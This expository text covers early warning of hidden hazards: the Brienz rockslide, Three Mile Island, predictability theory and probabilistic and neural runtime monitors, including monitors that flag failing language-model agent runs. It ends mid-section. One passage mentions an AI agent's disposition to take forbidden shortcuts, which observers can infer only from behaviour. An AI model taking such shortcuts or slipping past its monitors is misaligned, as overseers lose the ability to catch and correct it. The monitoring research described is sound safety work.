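# Early warning of hazards that cannot be measured directly: proxies, monitors and lead time

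## What does it mean to warn of a hazard that cannot be measured?

Early warning means raising an alarm about a harm before it happens, while somebody can still act. This is easiest when an instrument can measure the hazard directly, as a gauge measures a rising river. Many hazards cannot be measured this way. Engineers cannot see how far a crack has spread inside a mountain, a driver cannot see what the driver in the next lane plans to do, and nobody can directly check whether an AI system partway through a task will go on to delete the wrong files. People have to infer such hazards from things they can observe.

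A *hazard* is a condition that will or may lead to harm unless someone acts. The *hazard variable* is the quantity people would measure, if they could, to know how dangerous the present state is. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that people use to infer the hazard variable. A *monitor* is a rule that turns the observations so far into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

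### A mountainside and a software agent

Above the Swiss village of Brienz/Brinzauls, a block of about two million cubic metres of rock, which geologists named the Insel ("island"), had been speeding up since 2018. The hazard variable was the damage inside the block, above all how far it had broken through along the rupture plane, the surface some 50 metres down on which it would slide. No instrument recorded this damage, so the geologists tracked movement at the surface with radar, a robotic surveying station, cameras and fourteen satellite-positioning stations. Surface movement is the usual proxy for a failing slope. According to *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality of Ground Motion Data for Early Detection* (2026), the ground typically creeps in three stages before a collapse: initial, steady and accelerating. By March 2023 the Insel was moving more or less as one piece, and the angle of its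 movement suggested that the rupture plane was complete (Loew, Huwiler and colleagues, 2023, *Summary of the 15 June 2023 Brienz/Brinzauls rockslide collapse*).

In early May the surface was moving more than 100 millimetres a day. According to Euronews' *One hundred villagers in Switzerland flee* (2023), the authorities announced on Tuesday 9 May that up to two million cubic metres would collapse or slide within 7 to 24 days, and gave about a hundred residents until 6 pm on Friday to leave. The rock came down shortly after 11:30 pm on 15 June, 37 days after the announcement, and the debris stopped 35 metres from the school.

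The second case is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling software tools and reading their output. One complete execution of a task is a *run*. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such agents and compares two runs of the same task, restoring picture messaging on a phone. Both runs start with the same diagnosis and the same top-up of mobile data. In one, the agent then checks the phone's network mode and selects 4G/5G, and messaging works again. In the other, it calls a tool that is unavailable, repeats its repairs, leaves the phone on 2G and hands over the unsolved problem at step 20. That run is marked as failed only after it ends, but the monitor, using only the steps so far, raises its first alarm at step 13.

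### Why nobody can read the hazard directly

Sometimes the hazard variable exists now but no sensor reaches it. The rupture plane under the Insel had a definite depth and extent, but even after drilling fifteen boreholes into the wider landslide, geologists had only a preliminary sketch of it. In the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, the quantity that mattered was the height of the water over the reactor core. The reactor vessel had no instrument to measure this because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling system, and took a high reading there to mean that the core was covered. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that a valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping as steam. At least in principle,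 the remedy for hazards of this sort is clearly to install the missing sensor.

No sensor can measure a hazard that lies in the future. At step 5 of the phone task, the failure had not yet happened, and even a perfect record of everything up to then would have left the outcome uncertain. The same is true of whether a loosened block of rock will creep downhill or crash. Better data improve the estimate up to a point, but there are formal limits to how early a coming failure can be detected, and beyond that point the only way to learn the outcome is to wait.

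A disposition, such as another driver's intentions or an AI agent's readiness to take a forbidden shortcut, is harder to classify. It in some sense exists already, but it concerns what the driver or agent would do in circumstances that may not have arisen. It shows only in behaviour, which an observer can watch as it happens or test by setting up the circumstances. Either way, good conduct in a hundred ordinary situations is weak evidence about conduct in an unusual one. Researchers can also read a neural network's internal values while it works, which a person cannot do with another driver, but those values are another proxy that somebody has to interpret.

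Real cases mix these. At Brienz, the instruments could not reach the damage, and how the collapse would happen was not yet settled, so even a complete map of the cracks would have left much of the question unanswered.

### Why a warning is a judgement of probability

With all of these hazards, one reading can fit several hidden states. *A Unified Conceptual Framework for Gravitational Instabilities* (Faillettaz, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty in predicting landslides, rockfalls and glacier collapses. A slope may speed up because it is approaching failure or because of a temporary outside influence. It may also fail with no detectable sign beforehand.

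In the late 1870s another mass of rock at Brienz, the Igl Rutsch, broke loose within 500 metres of where the Insel later failed. The geologist Albert Heim described it as moving one to two metres a day in the winter of 1878. It then slowed, with seasonal variations, until its movement was imperceptible by the summer of 1881. The Insel passed through the same speeds in 2023 before reaching 80 metres a day and collapsing. Aaron, de Palézieux and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic analysis of flowlike landslides at Brienz/Brinzauls, Graubünden, Switzerland*, found that the two slides travelled at speeds five orders of magnitude apart, and they point to differences in the source rock and in the ground along the path. The comparison is loose, since Heim was watching a mass already on its way down. Still, nobody could have told the two slides apart from a speed of one to two metres a day alone.

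While the two phone-repair runs have identical records, a monitor that reads only those records must give both the same score. If half of all runs that begin this way fail, the right score then is one half, though it will look wrong in hindsight whether the run fails or succeeds.

A warning is a statement of probability, even when the public hears a prediction. In September 2022 the geologists at Brienz gave 60% to faster sliding with more rockfall, 30% to a moderately rapid debris slide and 10% to a very rapid rock avalanche. The event that followed was closest in speed to the 10% scenario. That does not refute the forecast, because outcomes with a probability of 10% should happen one time in ten. A quiet outcome does not refute a warning either. The authorities evacuated the village again in November 2024, over a different part of the slope, and lifted the ban only after 62 weeks, when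 the movement had slowed without the feared large collapse (Swissinfo's *Swiss landslide village habitable on Monday* gives the dates). This case alone cannot show whether the evacuation was a false alarm or a reasonable precaution, because judging the probabilities requires a record of many warnings.

### From hidden state to harm

People still have to act on an accurate probability. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) counts communication and preparedness as parts of an early warning system, alongside monitoring, and its definition in *Early warning system* adds that a failure in one part could make the whole system fail. The table follows both cases from monitoring to action. Its threshold for Brienz is the rule the authorities set for closing the village completely, as Swissinfo reported.

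| Link | Brienz/Brinzauls, 2023 | Agent repairing a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Damage inside the rock | Whether the run is on course to fail |
| Proxy | Speed of the surface | Actions so far and the feedback to them |
| Score | Estimated days until the rock breaks off | Estimated probability of failure |
| Threshold | Break-off expected within three to ten days | A fixed score, set on earlier successful runs |
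| Alarm | "Red phase", no entry even by day | First alert, at step 13 |
| Response | Residents stay away | A person inspects or stops the run |
| Harm | Rock hits people and houses | The task ends unsolved |

A proxy can mislead because its link to the hidden state is ambiguous, as just described, or because it gives no signal at all. Turning the proxy into a score takes a model, and the model can be wrong. The standard model for slopes is the inverse-velocity method. As a slope approaches failure, one divided by its speed tends to fall along a straight line, and the date at which the line reaches zero is the predicted date of failure. If a slope speeds up from 100 to 200 millimetres a day over ten days, its inverse velocity halves, so the line reaches zero ten days later. *Monitoring the risk of a tailings dam collapse through spectral analysis* (2023) warns that the trend often straightens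 out only in the last few weeks, which leaves little time to act. At Brienz, the trend never settled into a straight line. Schneider, Loew and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Dynamic Evolution of Compound Rockslides*, counted four surges in the final phase, each a rapid speeding-up that then stalled. A surge brings the predicted date closer and a stall pushes it back, and Loew and colleagues report that they had to keep revising every forecast.

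Next, someone has to choose the threshold for issuing a warning. If it is too high, the warning comes too late to help, but if it is too low, villages evacuate unnecessarily. Faillettaz notes that people stop believing warnings that come too early or too often.

The alarm must then reach a person who understands it. At Three Mile Island, alarms rang and warning lights flashed, but the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing coolant. When emergency water threatened to fill the pressurizer, they cut back the flow, and the core overheated. The response must also come in time. The European Geosciences Union gives the example of a ski resort that evacuates too late before an avalanche and leaves its visitors exposed in a traffic jam.

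Even a good response prevents only part of the harm. Evacuating Brienz moved people out of the rock's path but did nothing to the rock itself. Stopping an agent prevents its next step but does not undo the ones it has already taken. Monitors in real use are also hard to evaluate, because once an operator stops a run, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

### Onset, lead time and the time that is left

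Calling a warning early requires a moment to count from. That moment, the *onset*, is when observers take the failure or harm to begin, and it depends on a convention. The Insel collapsed at 23:36 according to seismic and radar data, but a large part of the block's bulging toe had already given way at 15:37 that day. One could even argue that the onset was in March, when the rupture plane seemed complete, which would make the evacuation in May two months late. Huang and colleagues count from the end of the run, at step 20, although a stricter judge might count from the first pointless repair.

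The same difficulty arises in text. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves, and defined the onset as the first token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) of the first loop. An AI judge marked the loops. People who checked its work confirmed 97% to 99% of its labels for whether a response was looping, but kept its starting point for the loop in only 74% to 92% of those cases.

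An alarm before the onset is an *early warning*, and an alarm at or after it is a *detection*. The *lead time* is the time of onset minus the time of the first alarm, so it is positive for a warning and negative for a late detection (some authors reverse the sign). The lead time was 37 days at Brienz, counted from the announcement, and seven steps for the failed phone repair.

The *warning horizon* is how far ahead a monitor has to predict, and it is easily confused with lead time. Huang and colleagues train separate versions of their monitor, including one that estimates the chance of failure within the next three steps and another that estimates the chance of failure at any later point. The three-step version may still raise its first alarm only one step before the end, or never raise one. At Brienz the horizon was 7 to 24 days, but the rock took 37 days to fall.

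People in danger care about the *usable lead time*, which is the lead time minus the time they need to notice the alarm, decide and act. If an alarm sounds 40 seconds before onset and the operator needs 25 seconds to respond, the usable lead time is 15 seconds. If it sounds only 20 seconds before onset, it is still an early warning by definition, but it comes five seconds too late to be useful. The villagers at Brienz had a little over three days to leave, which left about 34 days to spare. Had the authorities waited for the final acceleration, which the radar recorded from 23:28, the villagers would have had eight minutes. In industrial plants, this subtraction is part of the design. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) treats whether the operator has enough time to react as a critical question, and the IEC's international standard for plant alarms, *Management of alarm systems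 for the process industries*, covers allowable response times.

### AUROC and the false-alarm rate

Most published results on monitors are reported as one of two numbers. One is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it needs no threshold, but it ignores time, so measuring lead time properly requires other scores. De Negri and colleagues show how misleading the AUROC can be. Every looping response in their data ran until it hit the length limit, so a rule that flags a response only when it hits the limit has an almost perfect AUROC. That rule can never warn anyone in time, because by then the loop has used up the whole response.

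The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Before testing, operators can choose the highest rate they will accept, the *false-alarm budget*, and set the alarm threshold to stay within it. What the rate means depends on what counts as a case. Huang and colleagues set a budget of 10% and count each successful run as one case. A monitor that wrongly fires on 1% of single steps would raise a false alarm in about 18% of harmless 20-step runs if its errors were independent, which exceeds that budget. Where real failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false.

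## When can a hidden hazard be foreseen at all?

A false-alarm rate or an AUROC measures how one monitor performed on past cases, but it doesn't show whether a better monitor could exist. For machines simple enough to describe completely, engineers can answer that question with a definite yes or no before the machine runs.

A *discrete-event system* models a machine as always being in one of a finite number of states and moving between them when an event happens, such as a valve closing or a fan starting. The system is *partially observed* if sensors register only some of the events. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) sets out the standard model. The observer has a complete diagram of the states and the events that connect them, but sees only the observable events as they happen. From the record of these events, the observer works out the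 *compatible states*, which are all the states the machine could now be in after some sequence of events that would produce that record. The model also assumes that the machine never halts and never runs forever without an observable event, so the record keeps growing.

One of the events is a fault, and usually no sensor registers it. A system is *diagnosable* if the observer can always recognise a fault within a bounded number of steps after it happens. By then the record must rule out every state in which the machine is still healthy. A system is *predictable* (many papers write *prognosable*) if the observer can always announce a fault before it happens, without ever announcing one that does not come. This definition comes from Genc and Lafortune's *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems* (2009), which extends their 2006 conference paper.

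Every predictable system is also diagnosable, because a correctly announced fault must arrive within a bounded number of steps, and an observer who counts those steps knows afterwards that it has happened. But a diagnosable system is not always predictable. *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems* (Jéron, Marchand and colleagues, 2008) extends the theory from single faults to harmful sequences of events and gives a counterexample. After one observation, the machine in the example may still avoid the harmful sequence, and after the next it may already have completed it, so the observer can confirm the harm later but can never be certain of it in time to give a warning.

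### Boundary states and indicator states

Yin's test for predictability uses two kinds of healthy state. In a *boundary state*, the fault can be the next event. In an *indicator state*, the fault will happen within a bounded number of steps, whatever the machine does. A boundary state from which the machine can still avoid the fault is not an indicator state, and an indicator state may come many steps before a boundary state.

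The observer can safely raise an alarm once every healthy compatible state is an indicator state. If any is not, the machine may never fail, and the alarm may be false. The system is predictable if this rule always produces an alarm by the time the machine reaches a boundary state. It is therefore not predictable if a boundary state and a healthy non-indicator state can share the same record. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022) describes predictability as the necessary and sufficient condition for predicting faults with no false alarms and no missed faults.

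### Two paths that begin alike

Suppose a machine has two paths, one failing and one safe. Its first event, *a*, puts it on one of them, but looks the same either way. On the failing path, the machine then emits *b* and *c*, a fault occurs that no sensor registers, and the machine emits *r* from then on. On the safe path, it emits *b* and *d*, and then *h* from then on. The healthy states on the failing path are F1, F2 and F3, the failed state is X, and the states on the safe path are S1, S2 and S3. F1, F2 and F3 are all indicator states because the failing path has no exit, but only F3 is a boundary state.

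| Events so far, apart from the fault | Compatible states if c and d look different | Compatible states if c and d look alike |
|---|---|---|
| a | F1, S1 | F1, S1 |
| a, b | F2, S2 | F2, S2 |
| a, b, c | F3, X (alarm) | F3, X, S3 (no alarm) |
| a, b, d | S3 (safe) | F3, X, S3 (no alarm) |
| a, b, c, r | X | X (fault detected) |
| a, b, d, h | S3 | S3 (safe) |

If the sensor gives different readings at c and d, the observer can raise the alarm at c, so the fault is predictable. An alarm at a or b would be premature, because the machine could still be on the safe path.

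Now suppose the sensor gives the same reading for c and d. Zhao and colleagues represent such a sensor by an *observation mask*, which maps each event to the symbol the observer sees. The boundary state F3 then has the same observed record as S3, which never fails, so the fault is not predictable. It is still diagnosable, because r occurs only after the fault and the first r leaves X as the only possibility. If the failed machine emitted h instead of r, as the safe one does, the observer would never detect the fault.

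In this example the machine was bound to fail from its first event, so a sensor that could tell F1 from S1 would have allowed a much earlier alarm. If the paths instead forked only after b, the observer's record would be the same, but no sensor could justify an alarm before c, because until then the machine could still take either path. *Interval Predictability in Discrete Event Systems* (Grastien, 2018) likewise distinguishes an observer's uncertainty about what has happened so far from uncertainty about what will happen next.

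### How much warning the model guarantees

Plain predictability guarantees only that the alarm comes before the fault. In the two-path machine, the fault is the next event after c and might follow within a millisecond.

In *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, Cassez and Grastien (2013) therefore call a fault *k-predictable* if the observer can always announce it at least k steps ahead, again without false announcements. A system that is predictable k steps ahead is also predictable at any shorter distance, and plain predictability is the case k = 0. In *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025) count only observable steps and give a small example. Their machine fails after emitting either a, b, b or c, b, b, but it also has a safe path that begins with a hidden event and then emits a, a, b. After a single a, the observer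 cannot rule out the safe path. If b follows, the observer can rule it out, but only one more observation remains before the fault, so the fault is predictable one observation ahead but not two.

When the model includes clocks, the absence of an event can also help predict a fault. Cassez and Grastien describe a machine whose safe path always produces a certain event within two time units. If two units pass without that event, the fault will occur, but not for at least three more units. Without clocks, the same machine is only 0-predictable.

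These figures assume that someone is watching continuously. Another of the machines allows a lead of four time units, but only if the observer looks at exactly time 2. An observer who takes a reading every 0.6 units first sees the evidence at time 2.4 and has only 3.6 units left. One who takes a reading only once per unit gets the full four, because one of the readings happens to fall at time 2.

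A minimum lead is not always enough, because a warning that a part will fail in the next ten years rarely justifies stopping the machine today. Grastien adds a maximum. In an *(i, j)-predictable* system, there is a moment before every fault when the observer can tell that it will come at least i and at most j observations later. Grastien gives the example of an aircraft subsystem that produces one observation a minute. A warning with i = 30 and j = 10,000 is vague, but it gives the crew reason to stay near an aerodrome. A warning with i = 15 and j = 240 means a fault is between 15 minutes and four hours away, which justifies an unscheduled landing. Grastien also requires i to be at least 1, since with i = 0 the fault may already have happened. The two-path machine fails this stricter requirement even with the better sensor, because its silent fault can follow c before the observer sees anything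 else.

Engineers can check these guarantees by examining pairs of compatible states instead of every possible set of them, because one bad pair is enough to break predictability. A machine with 50 states has at most 2,500 pairs but about a million billion sets. Engineers build a *twin plant*, two copies of the model that run side by side and must always produce the same observations. They then search it for a moment when one copy is about to reach the fault while the other could stay safe forever. With this construction, Cassez and Grastien find the largest possible k in time that grows with the square of the model's size, and Grastien finds all the valid pairs (i, j) in a similar time. Adding clocks makes the problem PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for problems in that class.

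Yin points out that running the monitor does not require the full list of sets, because the observer can update the current set after each observation in polynomial time.

### Partial prediction, active control and late messages

A single unpredictable route to the fault is enough to make the whole system count as unpredictable. In *Weak Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems*, Miao, Jančar and colleagues consider this too strict for large systems, where limited sensors leave some faults unpredictable but cover others well. They call a system weakly prognosable if the observer can predict the fault with certainty on at least one route. Even this weaker condition is surprisingly hard to check. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a single machine and harder still for a system built from several modules. For labelled Petri nets, a kind of model that can have infinitely many states, Miao and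 colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide it in every case.

Operators can also change a machine's behaviour to make its faults predictable, which engineers call *active prognosis*. A supervising program watches the observable events and blocks some of the events it controls, so that the machine avoids paths on which dangerous and safe behaviour look alike. This also prevents some of the machine's normal behaviour. Hu and colleagues' algorithm looks for the least restrictive supervisor of a certain kind. They also give conditions under which each module of a large system can have its own supervisor, so that nobody has to model the whole system. *Active Prediction for Discrete Event Systems* (Haar, Haddad and colleagues, 2020) sets both a minimum and a maximum delay between prediction and fault, and proves that the resulting problem is EXPTIME-complete, which rules out an algorithm that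 is efficient in all cases.

Observations may also arrive late. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an air-heating unit in which a sensor detects abnormal dust, the fan then vibrates unnoticed, and in the next step the fan fails. Failure always follows the dust reading, so without delays the fault is predictable. If the reading can take up to two steps to arrive, the fault is unpredictable under the older definition of predictability, because the observer's record might stay empty until the failure, as it might for a healthy unit.

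Wang and colleagues consider that verdict too conservative. Their revised definition also counts readings that arrive at the moment of the fault. The fan's reading must have arrived by then, so they class its failure as predictable. This is generous, because in the worst case the reading arrives in the same step as the failure, and an alarm at that point only detects the failure, with no lead time. An operator who needs time to shut the unit down would need a stricter definition that requires earlier warning.

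### The information limit

All these results depend on the fact that a predictor must make the same prediction from identical records, as the two phone-repair runs illustrate. Cassez and Grastien use this limit in a short proof. If two histories have produced the same record, but one leads to the fault within k steps while the other can continue safely for ever, no predictor can be right about both.

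The same limit applies to monitors that give probabilities. If O is the observations so far, H is whether the harm will happen, and S is a score computed only from O, then S adds nothing once O is known: P(H | O, S) = P(H | O). This implies the data-processing inequality, I(H; S) ≤ I(H; O), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The score cannot contain more information about the harm than the observations do, whether it comes from a simple sum, a large neural network or a vote among a hundred monitors.

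Suppose 30% of the two-path machines are on the failing path and the sensor cannot distinguish c from d. After the third event every machine has the same record, so the best score for each is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm on every machine, including the 70% that are safe, if its threshold is below 0.3, and on none if its threshold is above 0.3. Its AUROC at that point is 0.5, and more training cannot improve it.

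To do better, someone has to change the record. An engineer can add a sensor, such as one that separates c from d. The observer can wait for the next event, which shortens the lead time, or test the machine to provoke a revealing response. Sometimes the monitor discards useful information and only needs to keep more of it. If the two paths had differed at the first event, for example, a monitor that used only the latest reading would miss that difference.

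A monitor may give much less warning than the observations allow. When it gives no early warning, the observations may contain no sign of the hazard, or they may contain one that the monitor does not detect. For example, probes (small classifiers that read a neural network's internal values) failed to find an advance signal in one language model, but this does not prove that those values contained none.

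### From guarantees to probabilities

A guarantee of predictability depends on the diagram being correct. Grastien notes that a correct model always leaves at least one state compatible with the observations, so a record that fits no state shows that the model is wrong. Omissions can be harder to notice. Suppose the two-path machine really had a third path, on which it emitted a, b, d and then failed, and the engineers had left that path out of the diagram. An observer with a perfect sensor would see d and declare the machine safe, and nothing in the record would contradict this until after the fault. An engineer can plausibly draw a complete diagram of an air-heating unit, but nobody has one for a mountainside, another driver or a language-model agent.

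The theory also leaves out how likely each path is. If one machine in a million recovered after emitting c, F3 would no longer be an indicator state and c would no longer justify an alarm, even though an alarm would be correct 999,999 times out of a million. By this standard the authorities at Brienz could not have ordered the evacuation in May 2023, because the Igl Rutsch had once slowed down from a higher speed than the Insel had reached by then.

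Most real monitors therefore estimate how probable the harm is, and their operators accept some errors. In the dissertation *Failure diagnosis and prognosis in stochastic discrete-event and cyber-physical systems*, for example, a detector recalculates the probability that no fault has occurred after each new observation, and uses it to decide whether to declare a fault. Such a detector can raise false alarms and miss real faults, but it can still be useful when a rare safe path makes certainty impossible.

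## How does a monitor estimate the risk of a state it cannot see?

A monitor that works with probabilities keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state based on the observations so far. The monitor updates this belief after each new observation, a process engineers call *filtering*. Filtering requires a *hidden Markov model*, a state diagram that also lists the probability of each move between states and the probability of each observation in each state. The fault observer in the last section could only rule out states that contradicted the record, while a filter also estimates how likely each remaining state is.

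### Predict, then update

A filter handles each new observation in two steps. It first uses the system's dynamics to predict how the belief should have changed since the last observation. If b(q) is the old probability of state q, the predicted probability of state s is

b′(s) = Σ b(q) × P(q → s), summed over all states q.

The filter then updates this prediction by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each state's predicted probability by the chance of the new observation z in that state, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

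b(s) = b′(s) × P(z | s) ÷ [Σ b′(q) × P(z | q)].

Suppose a machine enters a hazardous state with probability 0.02 at each step and never leaves it. It rattles in 10% of steps while it is safe and in 60% once it is hazardous. The machine is known to be safe at the start, then rattles three steps in a row.

| Step | Belief in the hazard beforehand | After the prediction | After the rattle |
|---|---|---|---|
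| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

In step 1, the chance that the machine is hazardous and rattles is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and the chance that it is safe and rattles is 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098. If it rattles, the probability that it is hazardous is therefore 0.012 / 0.110, or about 11%. One rattle is weak evidence because the machine is very probably still safe this early. But each rattle multiplies the odds of a hazard by six (0.6 / 0.1), so a short series of them is strong evidence.

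The absence of a rattle is also evidence. If the machine doesn't rattle in step 4, the belief falls from 0.85 to 0.71, because the silence makes it more likely that the three earlier rattles came from a safe machine. The fall doesn't reflect a possible recovery, since the model doesn't allow an unsafe machine to become safe again.

### From belief to risk

An alarm warns of future harm, so the monitor must convert its belief about the current state into a risk of an accident. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of an accident from that state within the warning horizon, and adds up the results. Suppose the chance of an accident within ten steps is 0.40 if the machine is already hazardous and 0.04 if it is still safe. The risk after one, two and three rattles is then 0.08, 0.21 and 0.34. Each figure is lower than the probability that the machine is hazardous, because a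 hazardous machine usually gets through ten steps without an accident. Some collision-avoidance logic for aircraft also takes account of uncertainty about the current state.

Engineers can calculate the chances of an accident in advance. Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues did this in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023) for two simulated water tanks with noisy level sensors. An accident meant a tank running dry or overflowing within ten steps. The calculation covered 51,005 starting situations and took a server about 24 hours. During operation, the monitor only looked up these values and weighted them by the estimated probability of each situation.

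The same experiment shows why a monitor should use the full belief instead of a single best guess. In 500 trials, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.867 with the full belief and 0.828 with only the average estimated water level. A version that received the true levels reached 0.870, so knowing the current levels exactly would have barely improved this monitor.

Sometimes a simple rule can replace the arithmetic. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, describe a car whose sensor detects a dry road but gives the same reading on ice as it does after the car has slid off the road. After the readings "dry, icy", the probability that the car is off the road is 1/10. After "dry, icy, icy", it is 13/22, or about 59%. If the threshold is 25% and the record has at most three readings, a rule that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is always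 correct, and the car needs no filter on board. Proving that such a rule is correct for a large model is much harder, since the problem is coNP-complete and has no known efficient general solution. Their prototype still produced rules that are provably correct on as many as 10²² different records.

### Choices without probabilities

A filter needs a probability for every move, and often nobody has one. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a plane that is coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. Engineers can measure how often the plane's camera system misjudges the vehicle's position, but they may have no data on when drivers decide to cross. The model therefore treats some moves as chance and others as open choices, which makes it a *Markov decision process*. Junges and colleagues define the risk of a record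 of observations τ as the worst case over these choices:

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ P_σ(π | τ) × r(π's last state), summed over all paths π.

Here π is a path of hidden states that the system may have taken, and r is the risk of the state where the path ends. Each σ is a *scheduler*, which is one way of settling every open choice. For any one scheduler, the sum is the ordinary risk from the previous section.

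In a small version of the landing problem, the plane passes through three zones, D2, D1 and D0, and the vehicle is on the right, in the middle or on the left. The camera reports the vehicle on the right, then in the middle, then on the left. Under one scheduler, the vehicle is equally likely to have stayed on the right or moved to the middle by the second report. The camera reports "middle" with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is in the middle and 1/3 if it is still on the right, so the monitor's belief becomes 9/13 for the middle and 4/13 for the right. After the third report, the belief is 0.999 that the vehicle has reached the left and only 0.0001 that it is in the middle with the plane in D0, the most dangerous combination.

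Another scheduler fits the same three reports but gives a probability of 0.0287 that the vehicle is in the middle and the plane is still in D1. Suppose the risk for a vehicle in the middle is 1 when the plane is in D0 and 0.5 when it is in D1, and the risk for a vehicle on the left is 0. The first scheduler then gives a risk of 0.0001 and the second about 0.014. Since the reports do not show which choices were open or taken, the monitor has to report at least the higher figure.

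### Why filtering blows up, and how model checking avoids it

The monitor tracks one set of states compatible with the observations if the model contains only open choices, and one belief (a probability distribution over states) if it contains only chance. If the model contains both, the monitor has to track a set of beliefs, because each way of settling the choices leads to a different one. The number of beliefs can multiply with every observation.

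The monitor can drop some of these beliefs. Risk is a weighted sum, so a belief that is a mixture of others is never riskier than the riskiest of them. But Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states in which 2ⁿ beliefs remain after this pruning. With n = 20, a model with 41 states leaves over a million beliefs.

More aggressive pruning is unsafe. Junges and colleagues prove that in some models, any of these beliefs could turn out to be the riskiest after further observations, so dropping one could make the monitor underestimate the danger. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. In one of their examples, the next observation can only come from the state whose probability was rounded to zero, so the monitor would assign probability zero to an observation that had just occurred.

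They solve this with *model checking*, which automatically calculates whether, or with what probability, a model reaches a given state. The algorithm makes one copy of the model for each observation so far, and every move leads from one copy to the next. It sends any path that contradicts an observation back to the start, so only paths matching the record can reach the end. Each state in the last copy leads to a final state called "harm" with a probability equal to its risk (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), and otherwise to "no harm". The highest probability of reaching "harm" is then exactly the trace risk.

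This avoids the blow-up because the algorithm has to find only one best choice for each state in each copy, and linear programming can find them all together in polynomial time. But the model grows with every observation, whereas a filter with a single belief stays the same size.

The theoretical worst case is a poor guide to whether filtering or model checking will be faster on a given problem. Junges and colleagues compared the two on 50 simulated records per problem, allowing one second per observation. On a landing problem with 41,820 states, filtering completed none of the records up to 100 observations, while model checking completed all 50. At 500 observations, model checking completed only 11 records with an exact solver, but still completed all 50 with a faster solver that is more prone to numerical problems. On a problem where a robot had to avoid another robot whose intended direction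 was hidden, filtering completed all 50 records of 500 observations, and model checking with the exact solver completed 45.

### Training a neural network to predict the hazard

Another way to save time during operation is to train a neural network in advance. This approach, called *neural predictive monitoring*, originally required the full state of the system as input. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, extended it to incomplete and noisy readings. They simulated six systems, including a pendulum balanced on a cart, three connected water tanks and a helicopter for which the monitor received only the altitude. They also used the simulator to label each state by whether it would lead to an unsafe one within the horizon, and trained on those labels.

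Cairoli and colleagues compared two designs. The end-to-end design classifies the readings directly as "safe" or "unsafe". The two-step design has one network that reconstructs the hidden states and another that predicts whether they lead to danger. Training the two networks separately causes a problem, because the second learns from exact states but then receives imperfect reconstructions. They therefore trained the two together as a final step.

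The monitor uses *conformal prediction* to express uncertainty. This method sets aside some cases with known answers and measures how badly the right answer fits the network's output in each. For a new case, it keeps every verdict except those whose misfit is unusually large compared with the misfits in the set-aside cases. At the 95% level, the verdicts it keeps include the right one in at least 95% of cases. If it keeps both "safe" and "unsafe", the monitor cannot tell them apart at that level.

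This guarantee covers all cases together, not the hazardous ones separately. If only 4% of cases are hazardous, a monitor that always outputs "safe" is right 96% of the time and still misses every hazard. The guarantee also requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning their order carries no information. Successive readings from one running machine violate this condition.

On independent test cases, the two-step design was 98.4% accurate for the pendulum and 99.8% for the helicopter. It made 157 errors in 10,000 pendulum cases, 91 of which were hazards it judged safe. Another classifier, trained to reject uncertain predictions, caught 81 of those 91. It rejected about 10% of all pendulum predictions, and a person or another system would have to handle those cases.

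Results were worse on sequences of overlapping readings, which are closer to real use. The two-step design's accuracy on the pendulum fell to 91.5%, and the classifier rejected 31% of its verdicts. The conformal sets still contained the right answer in 93% to 96% of cases across the six systems, although the theoretical guarantee no longer applied.

The trained monitor takes only about a millionth of a second per verdict on a graphics processor, plus up to two milliseconds to calculate the uncertainty. But it still depends on a model, because the simulator supplied all its training data. When Cairoli and colleagues made the water tanks' sensors noisier than in training, accuracy fell and the classifier rejected more verdicts. They suggest that a rising rejection rate could signal that conditions have changed.

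Later work has applied learned monitors to systems whose future depends on chance. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) builds on neural predictive monitoring, and *ProbGuard* (2025) uses a learned Markov chain to monitor language-model agents.

### Choosing which sensor to read

So far the monitor has had to make do with whatever readings arrive. If it can read only a few sensors at a time, it can also choose the ones that will most improve its forecast. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, train a monitor to do this. They measure its uncertainty by the *entropy* of the answer to one question: will the system fail within the next k steps? If the risk is p, the entropy is

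H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

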